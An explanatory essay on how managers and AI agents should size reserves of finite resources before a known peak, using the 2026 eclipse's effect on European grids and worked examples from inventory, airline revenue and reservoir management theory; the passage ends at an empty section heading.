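# Holding or spending reserves before a known peak in demand: how AI agents should manage finite resources

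## What is a safety margin, and what changes when the peak is known?

A safety margin is the gap between what a system can supply and the demand on it. Anyone who runs a power grid, a battery, a reservoir or a budget needs some margin, but whatever is held back could be earning money or doing useful work today. Often the manager cannot tell when the reserve will be needed, but sometimes the date is known years ahead. The total solar eclipse that crossed Spain on 12 August 2026 is an extreme case, because astronomers had timed it to the minute. PV Tech's *Solar eclipse to cut European solar capacity by 9.7GW* listed totality in advance at 8:28 pm for León, 8:29 for Zaragoza and 8:32 for Valencia.

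Solar panels generated about 13% of the European Union's electricity in 2025, so an eclipse now matters to grid operators. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage network operators, expected solar output to fall by up to 9.7 GW under clear skies between 19:15 and 21:30 Central European Summer Time. The EU has roughly 406 GW of solar panels, according to CTV News' *Europe readies for solar eclipse dip in power generation*, so the expected loss was little more than 2% of capacity, partly because the sun was already low. The speed of the drop was the harder problem. REN, which runs the Portuguese grid, forecast a loss of up to 35 MW a minute there in *Eclipse reduces solar power generation by 45%* (2026).

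Before the 2026 solar eclipse, grid operators briefed their control rooms, took extra solar forecasts from weather services and avoided planned grid outages during the eclipse. Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish grid, estimated in *Eclipse solar* (2026) that mainland Spain would probably lose about 5 GW of solar output, equal to 13% of peak demand on a typical August Wednesday. It announced that it would raise its usual reserves and safety margins but did not say by how much. In Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) issued an electricity margin notice, a request to the market for more available power. Ralston called this a standard tool and a precaution in *Solar eclipse Electricity Margin Notice*, a comment for the think tank Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit.

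The forecast for Spain was close. In *Impact of the August 12, 2026 eclipse on photovoltaic electricity generation* (2026), the French laboratory CESBIO compared Spanish solar output on the day of the eclipse with output on the days before and after, which were also mostly cloud-free. Output was 4,541 MW lower at 20:20, a loss about a tenth smaller than Red Eléctrica had planned for. Over the whole day, the lost energy was too small to distinguish from the effects of ordinary changes in the weather. Portugal kept its supply secure and continued to export a little power, with about 5 GW from hydroelectric plants and 1.35 GW from gas (REN, *Hydropower and natural gas ensure the stability of the power grid*, 2026).

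Britain's evening was more expensive. Energy Global's *Editorial comment*, citing The Telegraph, puts NESO's bill for additional electricity that day at £6.2 million, including premium rates for gas plants. Britain may not have needed all of it. NESO's *National Electricity Transmission System Status Report* (2026) for 12 August forecast a smallest margin of 12,260 MW, after an allowance for plant that might not be available. For the following day, with no eclipse, NESO forecast 6,948 MW. But demand and weather also differed between the two days, and some of the extra margin on 12 August may have been capacity offered in response to the notice.

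Ireland had less spare capacity. SEMO's *Dispatch of Temporary Emergency Generation* (2026), a message from the Irish market operator to traders, records that emergency generators ran from 18:55 to 20:21 that evening under a margin warning. The message gives no cause, so the eclipse may or may not have contributed.

### Capacity, stock and reserve

Capacity is how much a system can deliver at one moment, such as megawatts from a power station or running servers in a data centre. A stock is a quantity that runs down as it is used, such as water behind a dam, energy in a battery or money in an account. A system can run short of either. A battery that can deliver 100 MW and holds 200 MWh has enough capacity for a 100 MW peak, but at that output it is empty after two hours, so it cannot supply the last hour of a three-hour peak. The eclipse was almost entirely a capacity problem, while a cold,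 windless week is largely a stock problem.

Grid operators usually work with net demand, which is electricity demand minus wind and solar output. It is what all the other sources have to cover, and so the margin can be written as

margin = available capacity of the other sources − net demand.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a country uses 38 GW in the evening, gets 8 GW from solar and has 34 GW of other plant ready to run. Net demand is 30 GW and the margin is 4 GW. If an eclipse then cuts solar output by 5 GW, net demand rises to 35 GW even though consumption has not changed, and the system has a shortfall, or unmet demand, of 1 GW. Rooftop panels make consumption harder to measure because the operator does not meter all of them. REN pointed out that when these panels lose sunlight, their owners draw from the grid instead, so part of the lost solar output is recorded as extra consumption.

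The margin is a measurement that changes from minute to minute. A reserve is the part of a resource that somebody deliberately keeps unused, or can call back quickly, for later need. The electricity industry uses the word "reserve" on two quite different time scales.

Operating reserve is for the next minutes and hours. It consists of power plants, batteries or willing customers that can change their output or consumption fast enough when something breaks or a forecast is wrong. NESO's daily status reports list the largest single loss of generation the system is exposed to, which is the kind of event the reserve exists for. On 12 August it was 1,600 MW. A NESO spokesperson said in Energy Magz's *UK National Energy System Operator Adjusts Notices Amid Tight Power Market Conditions* that margin notices tell the industry the operator needs more supply to maintain its operational reserve.

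A planning reserve margin is the capacity planners expect to have at the year's peak, minus the forecast peak demand, divided by that demand. With 57.5 GW of capacity and a 50 GW peak, the margin is 15%. Britain uses a similar measure, stated in gigawatts. According to Drax's *NESO forecasts adequate but lower supply margins this winter* (2026), NESO's "de-rated margin" is the spare capacity expected at peak demand in an average cold spell, after the operator has set aside its operating reserve and discounted each plant's capacity for the chance that the plant is unavailable. The forecast for the winter of 2026/27 was 5.5 GW.

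A comfortable planning margin for a season does not guarantee enough spare supply on a particular evening. Rural Services Network's *NESO Publishes Summer Outlook 2026* (2026) reported that NESO expected enough supply to meet demand and reserve requirements from April to October. But there were repeated margin notices that summer, which Ralston attributes to heatwaves. The outlook covered the plant Britain could call on over the season, while a notice covers what will be ready to run at a particular hour the next day.

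### What is known about a known peak

A known peak is a future period of high need whose approximate time the manager knows. Everything else about it may be uncertain, and with the eclipse much was, even though the exact time was known.

The size of the solar loss depended on clouds. NESO's forecast allowed for just under 1.1 GW of lost output in Britain. Modo Energy, in *Wednesday's eclipse could break GB's solar ramp-down record* (2026), calculated that this would be enough on a partly cloudy evening, but that the loss could reach about 2.2 GW under a clear sky. The forecast could therefore be wrong by a factor of two even though the eclipse's timing was known. Operators can also overestimate the loss. During the eclipse of March 2015, German solar output fell by 9 GW where operators had feared 15 GW, according to Scientific American. In June 2021, the loss across continental Europe peaked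 at 4.9 GW, in line with the forecast, and Red Eléctrica (2021) reported no significant deviation in grid frequency.

An eclipse is a poor guide to other peaks because its length is known in advance. A retailer knows when its holiday sale begins but not how long the rush will last. A grid operator knows that January is cold but not whether the worst spell will run for two days or ten. This uncertainty matters little for capacity, since the same power station can serve the tenth day as well as the second. It matters more for a stock, which has to last until the peak ends.

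A safety margin also has to cover supply that fails during the peak. Sky News' *Use less electricity during solar eclipse, UK's biggest energy supplier urges customers* (2026) reported that heat and low rivers had forced nuclear plants in Romania and Hungary to close in the days before the eclipse. Agencia SINC's *La otra sombra del eclipse* described drought straining both nuclear and hydroelectric plants, and gave this as a reason for operators to coordinate extraordinary reserves. The eclipse didn't cause the drought, so that overlap was bad luck. Heatwaves are worse because the peak and the failures share a cause, and a manager who treats the two as independent will hold too little in reserve. Ralston notes that extreme heat raises demand from fans and air conditioning while it reduces the efficiency of gas and nuclear plants.

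Knowing the date of an event also doesn't help an operator who leaves it out of the forecast. A partial eclipse on 29 March 2025 cut Britain's solar output by up to 1.7 GW. Modo Energy found that NESO had not forecast any drop in output from small solar sites during the eclipse. Gas plants and batteries had to make up 73% of the gap through the balancing market, where the operator buys changes in output at short notice.

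### Preparing for a peak

A random failure allows none of this planning. In August 2019, a lightning strike and the failure of two large power plants cut power to about 1.1 million customers in Britain. Stoker reports in *UK battery storage firms eye post-blackout opportunities* that about 1 GW of flexible reserve helped to contain the incident. That reserve could help only because it was already on standby on an afternoon when nobody had a particular reason to expect trouble. Such reserves have to be available, and paid for, every hour of the year.

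Extra reserve for a known peak needs to exist only around the peak, which makes it much cheaper to hold. The warning also opens up measures that are useless against a surprise:

- The manager can refill. A battery can charge in the afternoon, a reservoir can hold back water in the preceding weeks, and a department can stop discretionary spending before the expensive quarter.
- Maintenance can move. A line or power station that is out for repair in a quiet month is available in the busy one. ENTSO-E's members kept planned outages clear of the eclipse for this reason.
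- Demand can move too. Octopus Energy, Britain's largest supplier, urged its customers to use less electricity during the eclipse.
- More supply can come from outside, through a margin notice or an arrangement with neighbouring grids, if the neighbours are not facing the same peak.

Most of these measures need advance notice, some much more than others. A household can delay its washing machine with an hour's notice, but a power station in the middle of an overhaul may need weeks to return to service. Fewer measures therefore remain available as the peak approaches, and an operator who waits for a perfect forecast of its size may have only the expensive ones left.

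Preparing for the eclipse doesn't replace the everyday operating reserve, because lightning can still strike during an eclipse. If the operator plans to meet the foreseeable 5 GW from the reserve it keeps for breakdowns, that reserve will already be in use when the first breakdown of the evening happens. Red Eléctrica was right to plan to raise its usual reserves, because a known event needs its own provision on top of the cover for unknown ones.

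### One battery, one evening

Suppose a battery can deliver 100 MW and its state of charge, the energy it holds at a given moment, is 50 MWh, enough for half an hour at full output. The central choice is whether to sell that energy now or wait for the evening.

British electricity prices varied widely on the day of the eclipse. The imbalance price, at which traders settle the difference between what they contracted and what they delivered, was lowest between 16:00 and 17:00, at £58 per MWh. It was highest between 18:30 and 19:00, at £265.89, while the Moon was still moving across the Sun. At those prices, the 50 MWh would have earned £2,900 in the late afternoon and about £13,300 in the early evening.

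At four o'clock the owner had only a forecast, not the actual prices that make the answer obvious afterwards. On a mild, windy evening the price might have stayed near £58, and the owner would have passed up a good sale and gained nothing by waiting. A battery that can recharge in between may avoid the choice. It can sell at two, charge again at four and be full by half past six, provided the first sale covers the cost of recharging and the energy lost in the process. If there is no time to recharge, or no cheap power to do it with, every megawatt-hour sold in the afternoon is unavailable in the evening. If the grid is then short of power, some customers lose their supply, which does more harm than the owner's forgone £10,400. How much of the 50 MWh to keep depends on how likely each outcome is and how much harm would come from keeping too much or too little.

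Programs increasingly make this choice. An AI agent here means a program that observes a situation, acts, observes the result and acts again, over many steps and without a person approving each one. Some agents are controllers trained by trial and error, and others are language models that act through software tools. Battery owners already leave charging and selling to automated trading systems, cloud companies let software start and stop servers, and developers have given language-model agents budgets to manage and small shops to run. An agent in charge of the battery above collects its £2,900 as soon as it sells at four, but the cost of that sale comes two and a half hours later, and only if supply turns out to be tight that evening.

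## How much should be held back?

An owner who decides in the afternoon how much energy to keep for the evening has the same problem as a newspaper seller who must order copies before knowing how many customers will come. Unsold copies are worthless the next day, and each copy the seller is short is a lost sale. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, and its solution applies to any stock that someone must set aside before knowing the demand.

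### The newsvendor rule

The overage cost, c_o, is what the seller loses on each copy left over. The underage cost, c_u, is what the seller loses on each customer who finds no copy. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, write the total cost of stocking a units when demand turns out to be D as

cost = c_o × (a − D)⁺ + c_u × (D − a)⁺

where the ⁺ means that a negative difference counts as zero, so at most one of the two terms applies on any day.

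The best order follows from considering one copy at a time. Suppose the seller has a copies and could add one more. With probability P(D > a) a customer buys it, which avoids a loss of c_u. Otherwise it goes to waste and costs c_o. Adding copies pays as long as c_u × P(D > a) is larger than c_o × P(D ≤ a), and the seller should stop when the two are equal. That happens when

P(D ≤ a) = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

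The fraction on the right is the critical fractile. A seller who buys at 50 cents and sells at $2 loses $1.50 on a missed sale and 50 cents on a leftover copy, so the fractile is 0.75. The best order meets all demand on three days out of four, so a seller who never ran out would be ordering too much.

### Littlewood's rule

A flight has a fixed number of seats, and the airline can choose how many to keep for late bookings. Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC worked out a rule for this in 1972, in a paper later reprinted as *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (2005). He wanted to maximise the revenue from a flight rather than the number of passengers on it. Discount passengers tend to book first, so an airline that accepts all of them may have no seats left for people who would have paid the full fare.

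The derivation in van Ryzin and Talluri's *An Introduction to Revenue Management* (2005) also goes one unit at a time. Suppose x seats remain and a customer asks for one at the discount fare. If the airline accepts, it collects that fare for certain. If it refuses, it sells the seat at the full fare only when at least x full-fare customers turn up later. So it should refuse when the full fare, multiplied by the probability of that many customers, exceeds the discount fare. With many seats left the probability is low and the airline should accept. As seats sell, the probability rises, until at some number y the airline should stop selling at a discount. That number is the protection level, the amount kept back from present uses for a later and more valuable one. If demand can take any value, and not only whole numbers, the protection level satisfies

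P(peak demand > y) = value now / value at the peak.

Gallego and Topaloglu (2019), in *Single Resource Revenue Management with Independent Demands*, describe a plane with 200 seats and fares of $60 and $100. Full-fare demand averages 80 and follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent arrivals. The airline should protect 78 seats for full-fare passengers and sell at most 122 at a discount. The answer is the same whether 130 or 1,000 people want the discount, so a long queue for discounted tickets is no reason to sell a protected seat.

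Littlewood's rule is the newsvendor rule applied to airline seats. If an airline protects a seat and flies it empty, it loses the discount fare, so c_o is the value now. If it sells the seat at the discount fare and then turns away a full-fare customer, it loses the difference between the fares, so c_u is the value at the peak minus the value now. The two costs add up to the value at the peak, so the critical fractile is 1 − (value now / value at the peak). An airline that follows the rule therefore runs short of seats for full-fare customers with probability value now / value at the peak.

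### The battery example

Suppose a battery holds 100 MWh and has no chance to recharge before the evening. Energy sells for $50 per MWh now and will be worth $500 at the peak. The need at the peak is uncertain and follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 70 MWh and a standard deviation of 15 MWh. The ratio of the two values is 0.1, so the owner should hold the amount that the need will exceed with a probability of 10%. For a normal distribution, van Ryzin and Talluri write the protection level as

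y = mean + z × standard deviation

where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves the right probability in the upper tail. For 10%, z is about 1.28. The owner should therefore hold 70 + 1.28 × 15, or about 89 MWh, and sell 11 MWh now.

The table shows the average result of holding this amount and three others, if energy left over after the peak is worth nothing.

| Held (MWh) | Average left over (MWh) | Average shortfall (MWh) | Value of holding the last MWh | Average total value |
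|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 6.0 | 6.0 | $250 | $33,508 |
| 80 | 12.3 | 2.3 | $126 | $34,867 |
| 89 | 19.7 | 0.7 | $51 | $35,184 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 0.1 | $11 | $34,936 |

The value of holding, also called the shadow price, is the expected value of keeping one more unit for later. For the 70th MWh it is $250, because there is an even chance that it will be needed when energy is worth $500. By the 89th MWh it falls to about $50, which is what a buyer will pay now.

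An owner who holds only the average need loses about $1,680 compared with the best choice, while one who holds everything loses about $250. When energy is ten times as valuable at the peak, it is much better to hold too much than too little. Language models lean towards holding the average. Those tested in *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) ordered too close to mean demand.

A better forecast lets the owner hold less. If the standard deviation is 5 MWh instead of 15, the right amount falls to about 76 MWh and the average total value rises to about $36,060. But uncertainty justifies holding more only when the value now is less than half the value at the peak. If energy were worth $80 in the evening, the ratio would be 0.625 and z would be negative. The owner should then hold about 68 MWh with the good forecast and about 65 MWh with the poor one.

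An owner who follows the rule runs short on one evening in ten. That may be acceptable to a trader who misses some sales, but it is far too often for a hospital or a city. For such cases, Gallego and Topaloglu add a penalty for each unit of unmet demand to the value at the peak. If a missing MWh costs $5,000 in total, the acceptable probability of a shortfall drops to 1% and the formula gives about 105 MWh. The battery can't store that much, so the owner should hold everything. There is still a 2.3% chance that the need exceeds 100 MWh, and only extra supply or lower demand can reduce that risk.

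### Reservoirs and hedging

A reservoir manager has to supply water over many months, and water may be worth as much this month as in any later one. The simplest approach, the standard operating policy, is to meet each month's demand in full, or release everything if there isn't enough, and store only what remains. Hedging means accepting a small shortage now to reduce the risk of a large one later.

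Draper and Lund (2004), in *Optimal Hedging and Carryover Storage Value*, work out how much to hedge. Let A be the water available, R the amount released for use now and S the amount stored, so that R + S = A. The function B(R) is the benefit of the release, and C(S) is the carryover storage value, which is the expected future benefit of the stored water. The manager wants B(R) + C(S) to be as large as possible. If the last unit released brings more benefit than the last unit stored, the manager gains by releasing more and storing less. If it brings less, the manager should do the opposite. At the best split neither change helps, which means that the marginal benefit of release equals the marginal value of storage:

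dB/dR = dC/dS.

Littlewood's rule has the same form. The marginal benefit of release is the current price of a unit, and the marginal value of storage is the unit's value at the peak multiplied by the probability that it will be needed then.

In one of Draper and Lund's illustrations, releasing R units yields a benefit of B(R) = 1,000R − 60R², storing S units yields C(S) = 800S − 30S², and a full delivery is 8 units. Suppose 8 units are available. Under the standard operating policy, the manager releases them all, although the marginal benefit of release falls to 40 at the eighth unit and the marginal benefit of storage starts at 800. Equating the two marginal benefits, 1,000 − 120R and 800 − 60S, gives a release of about 3.8 units and storage of about 4.2. This raises the total benefit from 4,160 to about 5,760. If fewer than about 1.7 units are available, the manager should release them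 all, because each is worth more in use than in storage.

Hedging replaces one large shortage with several smaller ones without adding any water. Whether this helps depends on how the harm grows with the size of the shortage. If the harm is proportional, a shortage of 10 units in one month is as bad as a shortage of 5 in each of two months, so the manager gains nothing by saving water and may lose some to evaporation or spills. If the harm grows with the square of the shortage, the large shortage does 100 units of harm and the two smaller ones do 50 in total. The harm from a water shortage usually grows faster than the shortage itself because people give up the least valuable uses first, as when a household stops watering the lawn long before it stops washing.

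Draper and Lund conclude that hedging is never optimal when the benefit of release is linear, meaning that every unit up to the full delivery is worth the same. Lund (1996), in *Developing Seasonal and Long-term Reservoir System Operation Plans using HEC-PRM*, includes a further condition, that the standard operating policy is optimal if losses are linear and also constant from one period to the next. Losses aren't constant when there is a known peak. In the battery example, each missing MWh costs the same $500, but a unit is worth ten times as much in the evening as in the afternoon, so holding a reserve is worthwhile even though the harm is only proportional. Where a unit is worth the same in every period, hedging is worthwhile only if large shortages do more than proportional harm.

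Holding back water also helps only if dry periods last. If heavy rain always refills the reservoir after a single dry month, the water the manager saved will spill, and users will have gone short for nothing. Lund calls this futile hedging. *Hedging rule for reservoir operations* (You and Cai, 2008) extends the analysis to include uncertain inflow and evaporation.

According to Lund, operators rarely follow the standard operating policy strictly, because they want to keep some water for an extreme shortage. Many cut deliveries in stages. The plan for the Occoquan Reservoir in Virginia set no restrictions while the reservoir held more than 4,300 million gallons. Below that level, customers were to receive 95% of their normal supply, then 90% below 3,400 million and 80% below 1,900 million. Below 1,100 million, the local government would stop every use not essential to health and safety. Such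 a plan causes small shortages more often. In a 1990 study that Lund describes, the standard operating policy met the full target more reliably than hedging that continued even when there was enough water for full delivery. A manager judged only by the number of shortages therefore has a reason not to hedge.

### When the assumptions fail

In the battery example, the owner knows what a missing unit costs. Real owners seldom do, because customers bear the cost of a blackout and it isn't billed to anyone. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) estimated this cost for Texas by surveying customers, and the state's regulator adopted a figure of $35,685 per MWh for planning, as Utility Dive reported. At that figure, the battery owner should hold about 115 MWh, compared with 105 MWh at $5,000. The difference is small for a sevenfold increase in cost because the probability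 of very high needs falls quickly in a normal distribution. The choice of whose losses to count matters more. An owner who earns $500 per MWh and ignores the harm to customers will hold 89 MWh, while those customers would want the whole battery kept full. Some electricity markets put a price on reserves to narrow this gap.

The bell curve is an assumption too. Suppose instead that a cold snap raises the need to 110 MWh on one evening in eight, and that the need on every other evening is about 64 MWh. The mean is still 70 and the standard deviation is still about 15. But the chance of needing more than 89 MWh is now 12.5%, above the acceptable 10%, and it stays at 12.5% up to 110 MWh. The owner should hold all 100 MWh. A planner who knows only the mean and the standard deviation can't tell this case from the bell curve.

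Past records often understate the peak. If a battery started every evening with 80 MWh and ran empty on the worst ones, its log shows 80 MWh delivered on evenings when people may have needed 95. Kumar and Mouchtaki show that more records of this kind can't fix the problem, because very different peaks would leave the same log. They measure performance by regret, the extra cost compared with a manager who knows the true distribution of demand. A standard statistical method for incomplete records stopped improving after a few tens of observations. But with 50 observations, replacing one with a day of deliberately high stock cut the worst-case regret by about 23.5%, and replacing five cut it by about 61%. It can therefore be worth holding more than the rule requires on a few occasions to find out how high the need goes, though measuring unmet demand directly is cheaper where an operator can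 do it.

Both rules also maximise the average result. Van Ryzin and Talluri argue that this suits airlines, which make the same kind of decision for many flights every day, so good and bad outcomes even out. A grid meets its worst winter peak only once a year, so outcomes have less chance to even out, and its operator may care more about the bad years than about the average. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *Beyond Expected Profit*, find that focusing on bad outcomes makes learning from data much slower. For a manager who cares about the average, halving the worst-case regret takes about four times as much data. For one who cares about the average of the worst outcomes, it takes about sixteen times as much, even with the best possible method. The usual method, choosing whatever would have worked best on past data, may leave some regret however much data there is. A grid operator who sees one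 winter peak a year has very little data to learn from under either goal.

Littlewood's formula also assumes that present and later demand are independent. *Allocation of Airline Seats between Stochastically Dependent Demands* generalises it to cases where they move together. This often happens with batteries, because a heatwave raises both the afternoon price and the evening need. If a hot afternoon raises the expected need from 70 to 80 MWh, the owner should hold 99 MWh instead of 89, unless the afternoon price has risen enough to justify selling. An owner who considers only the afternoon price will sell on the days when evening need is likely to be high.

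Finally, there may be more than one peak. Suppose a cold spell lasts two evenings, each with a need of 70 MWh, and the battery can't recharge in between. If the owner meets the first evening's need in full, 30 MWh is left for the second, which falls 40 MWh short. If the owner releases 50 MWh each evening, both fall 20 MWh short. The total shortfall is the same, so the choice depends on whether one large shortage does more harm than two half its size, as it does for a reservoir. With many periods, the owner has to recalculate the value of holding energy at each step.

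### What an unused reserve costs

An owner who holds 89 MWh has about 20 MWh left over on an average evening. At $50 per MWh, that is nearly $1,000 in lost sales. Some energy is left over on nine evenings out of ten, so a leftover is not evidence that the owner held too much. It is fairer to judge the decision by the forecast the owner had at the time.

Holding back too much costs less if the leftover energy keeps some value. Unlike an airline seat left empty at take-off, energy left in a battery after the peak can still be used the next morning. Gallego and Topaloglu subtract this salvage value, the amount a leftover unit will fetch afterwards, from both the value now and the value at the peak. If the owner can sell leftover energy for $30 per MWh after the peak, the ratio becomes 20/470 and the right amount to hold back rises from 89 to about 96 MWh.

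Some reserves can also earn money before the peak. Gallego and Topaloglu describe callable products, where an airline sells a seat at a discount, or with a promise of compensation, in return for the right to take it back. A computing cluster can likewise run low-priority jobs on its spare servers and stop them when the peak arrives. This works for capacity, such as seats and servers, but not for a stock such as stored energy, which can't be recovered once a customer has used it.

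The owner can also limit the cost by holding a large reserve only when there is a warning. *Adaptive Reliability Reserves for Residential Battery Fleets* (2026) describes two commercial practices for home batteries that trade in the electricity market and provide backup in a power cut. Base Power keeps at least 20% of the charge in reserve. Tesla's Storm Watch charges the battery towards its maximum when there is a qualifying weather alert.

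An owner's loss from holding too much depends mainly on the ratio of the two values. In the original example, holding all 100 MWh costs less than 1% of the average total value. If energy is worth only $80 at the peak, the best choice is to hold about 65 MWh, for an average total of about $6,650. Holding all 100 MWh would then bring in about $5,590, or 16% less.

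## How should the reserve change as the peak approaches?

A battery owner who decides at two o'clock to hold 89 MWh for the evening can change that decision at three or four. By then the forecast has improved and there is less time left to recharge. Littlewood's rule gives one protection level for one decision, but when the owner can decide several times before the peak, the right amount to hold each time depends on what the owner will be able to do later.

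### The Bellman equation

Dynamic programming, which the American mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, solves such problems backwards, from the last period to the first. Let s be the stock at the start of period t, and let V_t(s) be the largest total benefit the manager can expect from that period onwards. If the manager uses u units now, the immediate benefit is r_t(u). The remaining s − u units pass to the next period, together with any refill q. The Bellman equation is

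V_t(s) = max over u of { r_t(u) + E[V_{t+1}(s − u + q)] }

where u can't exceed s, and E is the average over everything still uncertain. The last period has no future to consider, so the manager can work out its V directly for every possible stock. Those values go into the equation for the period before, and so on back to the present. The equation also allows for news, because V_{t+1} assumes that the manager will make the best use of whatever has become known by then.

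The value of holding is the derivative of the second term with respect to the stock carried forward, S = s − u:

value of holding = dE[V_{t+1}(S + q)] / dS.

The manager should stop using units when using the next one now would be worth less than holding it, as in Draper and Lund's hedging rule. That rule takes the value of stored water as given, while the Bellman equation calculates it from later decisions.

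Reservoir engineers call the value of keeping water in storage the "water value". Affognon, Ndiaye and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic inflows and seasonal water value at Manantali*, modelled a reservoir in the Senegal River basin. Compared with greedy releases, releases based on the water value cut costs by 1.5% when the reservoir could store a tenth of an average month's inflow, and by 17% when it could store four months' worth. *Operational Valuation for Energy Storage under Multi-stage Price Uncertainties* (2019) applies the same equation to a battery, with the state of charge as the stock.

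### Ten units and three periods

Suppose a manager has 10 units and no way to refill. Periods 1 and 2 each offer up to 4 ordinary uses, worth 1 each. The peak comes in period 3 and needs either 4 or 8 units, with equal probability, and each unit of shortfall subtracts 5 from the total value. The manager learns the size of the peak before period 2.

In period 2, if the peak needs 4 units, the manager keeps 4 and spends up to 4 of the rest on ordinary uses. If it needs 8, the manager keeps 8, or everything if fewer are left, because a unit saves 5 at the peak and earns only 1 in period 2. The table shows the results for each amount the manager might spend in period 1.

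| Spent in period 1 | Left over | Later result if the peak needs 4 | Later result if the peak needs 8 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **4** |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | −5 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | −10 | 0 |

The best plan is to spend 2 units in period 1, then none in period 2 if the peak will be large or 4 if it will be small. The expected total is 4 units.

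The value of holding explains why the manager should stop at 2. The eighth unit carried forward will be worth 5 if the peak is large and 1, from an ordinary use, if the peak is small. Its value of holding is therefore 3, more than the 1 it would be worth in period 1. A ninth unit would add 1 if the peak is large and nothing if the peak is small, because the other eight already cover every ordinary use in period 2. Its value of holding is only 0.5, so the manager should spend it now.

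A manager who has to fix the whole plan in advance does best by spending 2 units and holding 8, for an expected total of 2. Holding only 4 earns 6 from ordinary uses but incurs 10 in expected penalties, for a total of −4. Meeting all ordinary demand earns 8 but leaves only 2 units for the peak, a shortfall of 2 or 6, so the expected total is 8 − 20 = −12.

Being able to respond to the news is thus worth 2, half of the best plan's total. Hearing it before period 1 would add nothing, because the manager would then spend 6 units before a small peak and 2 before a large one, which also averages 4. The manager can safely spend two units in either case, and can hold four more until the news arrives without losing any value, because period 2 has room for them.

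### Why the protection level moves

In the earlier battery example, a better forecast lowered the protection level from 89 MWh to 76, but that assumed the expected need stayed at 70 MWh. If the better forecast puts the need at 85 MWh, the owner should hold 91, more than the original 89. *Locational Energy Storage Bid Bounds for Facilitating Social Welfare Convergence* (2025) finds that the value of stored energy rises with the standard deviation of the real-time price. Owners who assume more uncertainty can therefore justify withholding more energy from the market.

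The chance to refill matters at least as much. Suppose the battery can recharge for $40 per MWh before the evening and loses 15% of the energy in the process. Replacing one MWh then costs about $47, so selling at $50 is profitable even if the owner is certain to need that energy later. Once it is too late to recharge, the value of holding the 70th MWh rises from $47 to $250.

The speed of charging determines how quickly the protection level has to rise. If the battery can add 25 MWh an hour, an owner who wants 89 MWh by the evening needs at least 39 MWh with two hours of charging left and 64 MWh with one. An owner who held the full 89 MWh all afternoon would turn down profitable sales for no benefit.

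During the peak, the protection level should fall again. If a three-hour peak requires 30 MWh each hour, the manager needs 90 MWh at the start, 60 after the first hour and 30 after the second. Once the peak is over, any leftover energy is useful only for sale or for the next peak. A manager who lets customers go short in the last hour to keep the battery full is also misusing the reserve.

Affognon, Ndiaye and colleagues (2026), in *InFlow*, calculated the value of holding water in a synthetic reservoir whose driest weeks coincide with peak demand. That value rose to about 2.3 times its annual average as the dry season approached, then fell sharply when the reservoir began to refill. Holding back the same amount of water all year would have been too much at some times and too little at others.

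### Planning with a rolling horizon

Solving the Bellman equation becomes impractical for large systems because it requires a value for every combination of stocks. With 30 reservoirs and only ten possible levels in each, there are 10³⁰ combinations. Many operators use rolling-horizon planning instead, which control engineers call model predictive control. The planner forecasts the next day or week, finds the best schedule for that period and carries out only the first part. It then moves that period forward, updates the forecast and solves the problem again.

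This uses new information well, but a planner ignores anything beyond the end of its window. In the three-period example, a planner that sees two periods at a time starts with 10 units and sees only 8 ordinary uses, so it spends 4. In period 2 it sees the peak, but only 6 units are left, and the expected total is 0 instead of 4. A planner that sees one period at a time spends 4 twice and ends up with −12. Each schedule is optimal within its window, where leftover units are worth nothing.

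One remedy is a longer window. *How long is long enough?* (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether the window is long enough. The planner solves the problem twice, once with the store as empty as possible at the end of the window and once with it as full as possible. If both solutions leave the same amount in store at the end of today, nothing after the window could change today's best decision. If the amounts differ, the window is too short, though sometimes no window is long enough.

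Prat and colleagues applied the test to three months of Danish electricity prices, planning one day at a time. The usual 48-hour window was often too short for a store that could empty in 9 hours, and always too short for one that took 45 hours to empty. The longest window required was 410 hours. The required length depended on the order of the prices as well as their values. In one case, reordering the same prices changed it from 36 hours to 91. These results assume perfect price forecasts, and real forecasts become less reliable as the window gets longer.

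The damage depended heavily on the type of store. A two-day window reduced profit by 0.1% for the fast store, 10% for the slow one, and 49% for a slow store that leaked 1% of its energy every hour. Requiring each day to end with as much energy as it began with did even more harm, turning the leaky store's potential profit of about €41 into a loss of €11. The best schedule kept that store nearly empty, while the rule kept it half full. A fixed target meant to prevent the planner from draining the store can therefore make it hold far too much.

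The other remedy is to assign a terminal value to whatever is left when the planner's window ends. The planner then compares each use with that value instead of with zero. If the terminal value equals the true expected value of the stock, even a planner that sees only one period will make the right decision.

Assigning the same value to every leftover unit usually isn't good enough. Suppose the planner in the three-period example sees only period 1 when it decides how much to spend there, then makes the best decisions in later periods. If each leftover unit is worth less than 1, the planner spends 4 units in period 1 and its expected total is 0. If each is worth more than 1, it spends nothing in period 1 and its expected total is 3. To reach an expected total of 4, the first eight leftover units have to be worth more than 1 each and the last two less than 1 each, so the terminal value of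 each additional unit has to fall as the stock grows.

For a reserve that repeats a similar cycle every day, the planner can calculate the terminal value by iteration. *Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage* (2014) suggests first solving the problem with a terminal value of zero. The planner then uses the value of energy at the start of that solution as the terminal value for the next one, and repeats this until the decisions stop changing. In an informal test, this kept the battery from emptying at the end of the window.

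Electricity markets face the same problem. Alderete points out in *Performance of batteries in CAISO during the 2022 heat wave* that California's real-time dispatch looks only 50 minutes ahead. CAISO, the state's grid operator, proposed in *Tariff Amendment Price Formation Enhancements* (2024) to let batteries bid above the usual price cap to reflect what their energy could earn later. Such a bid works like a terminal value, and it can be too high. CAISO's market monitor, DMM, warned in *DMM comments on Storage Design and Modeling straw proposal* (2026) that overestimating storage costs could let batteries with local market power charge far more than their true costs.

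### Valuing water left for next year

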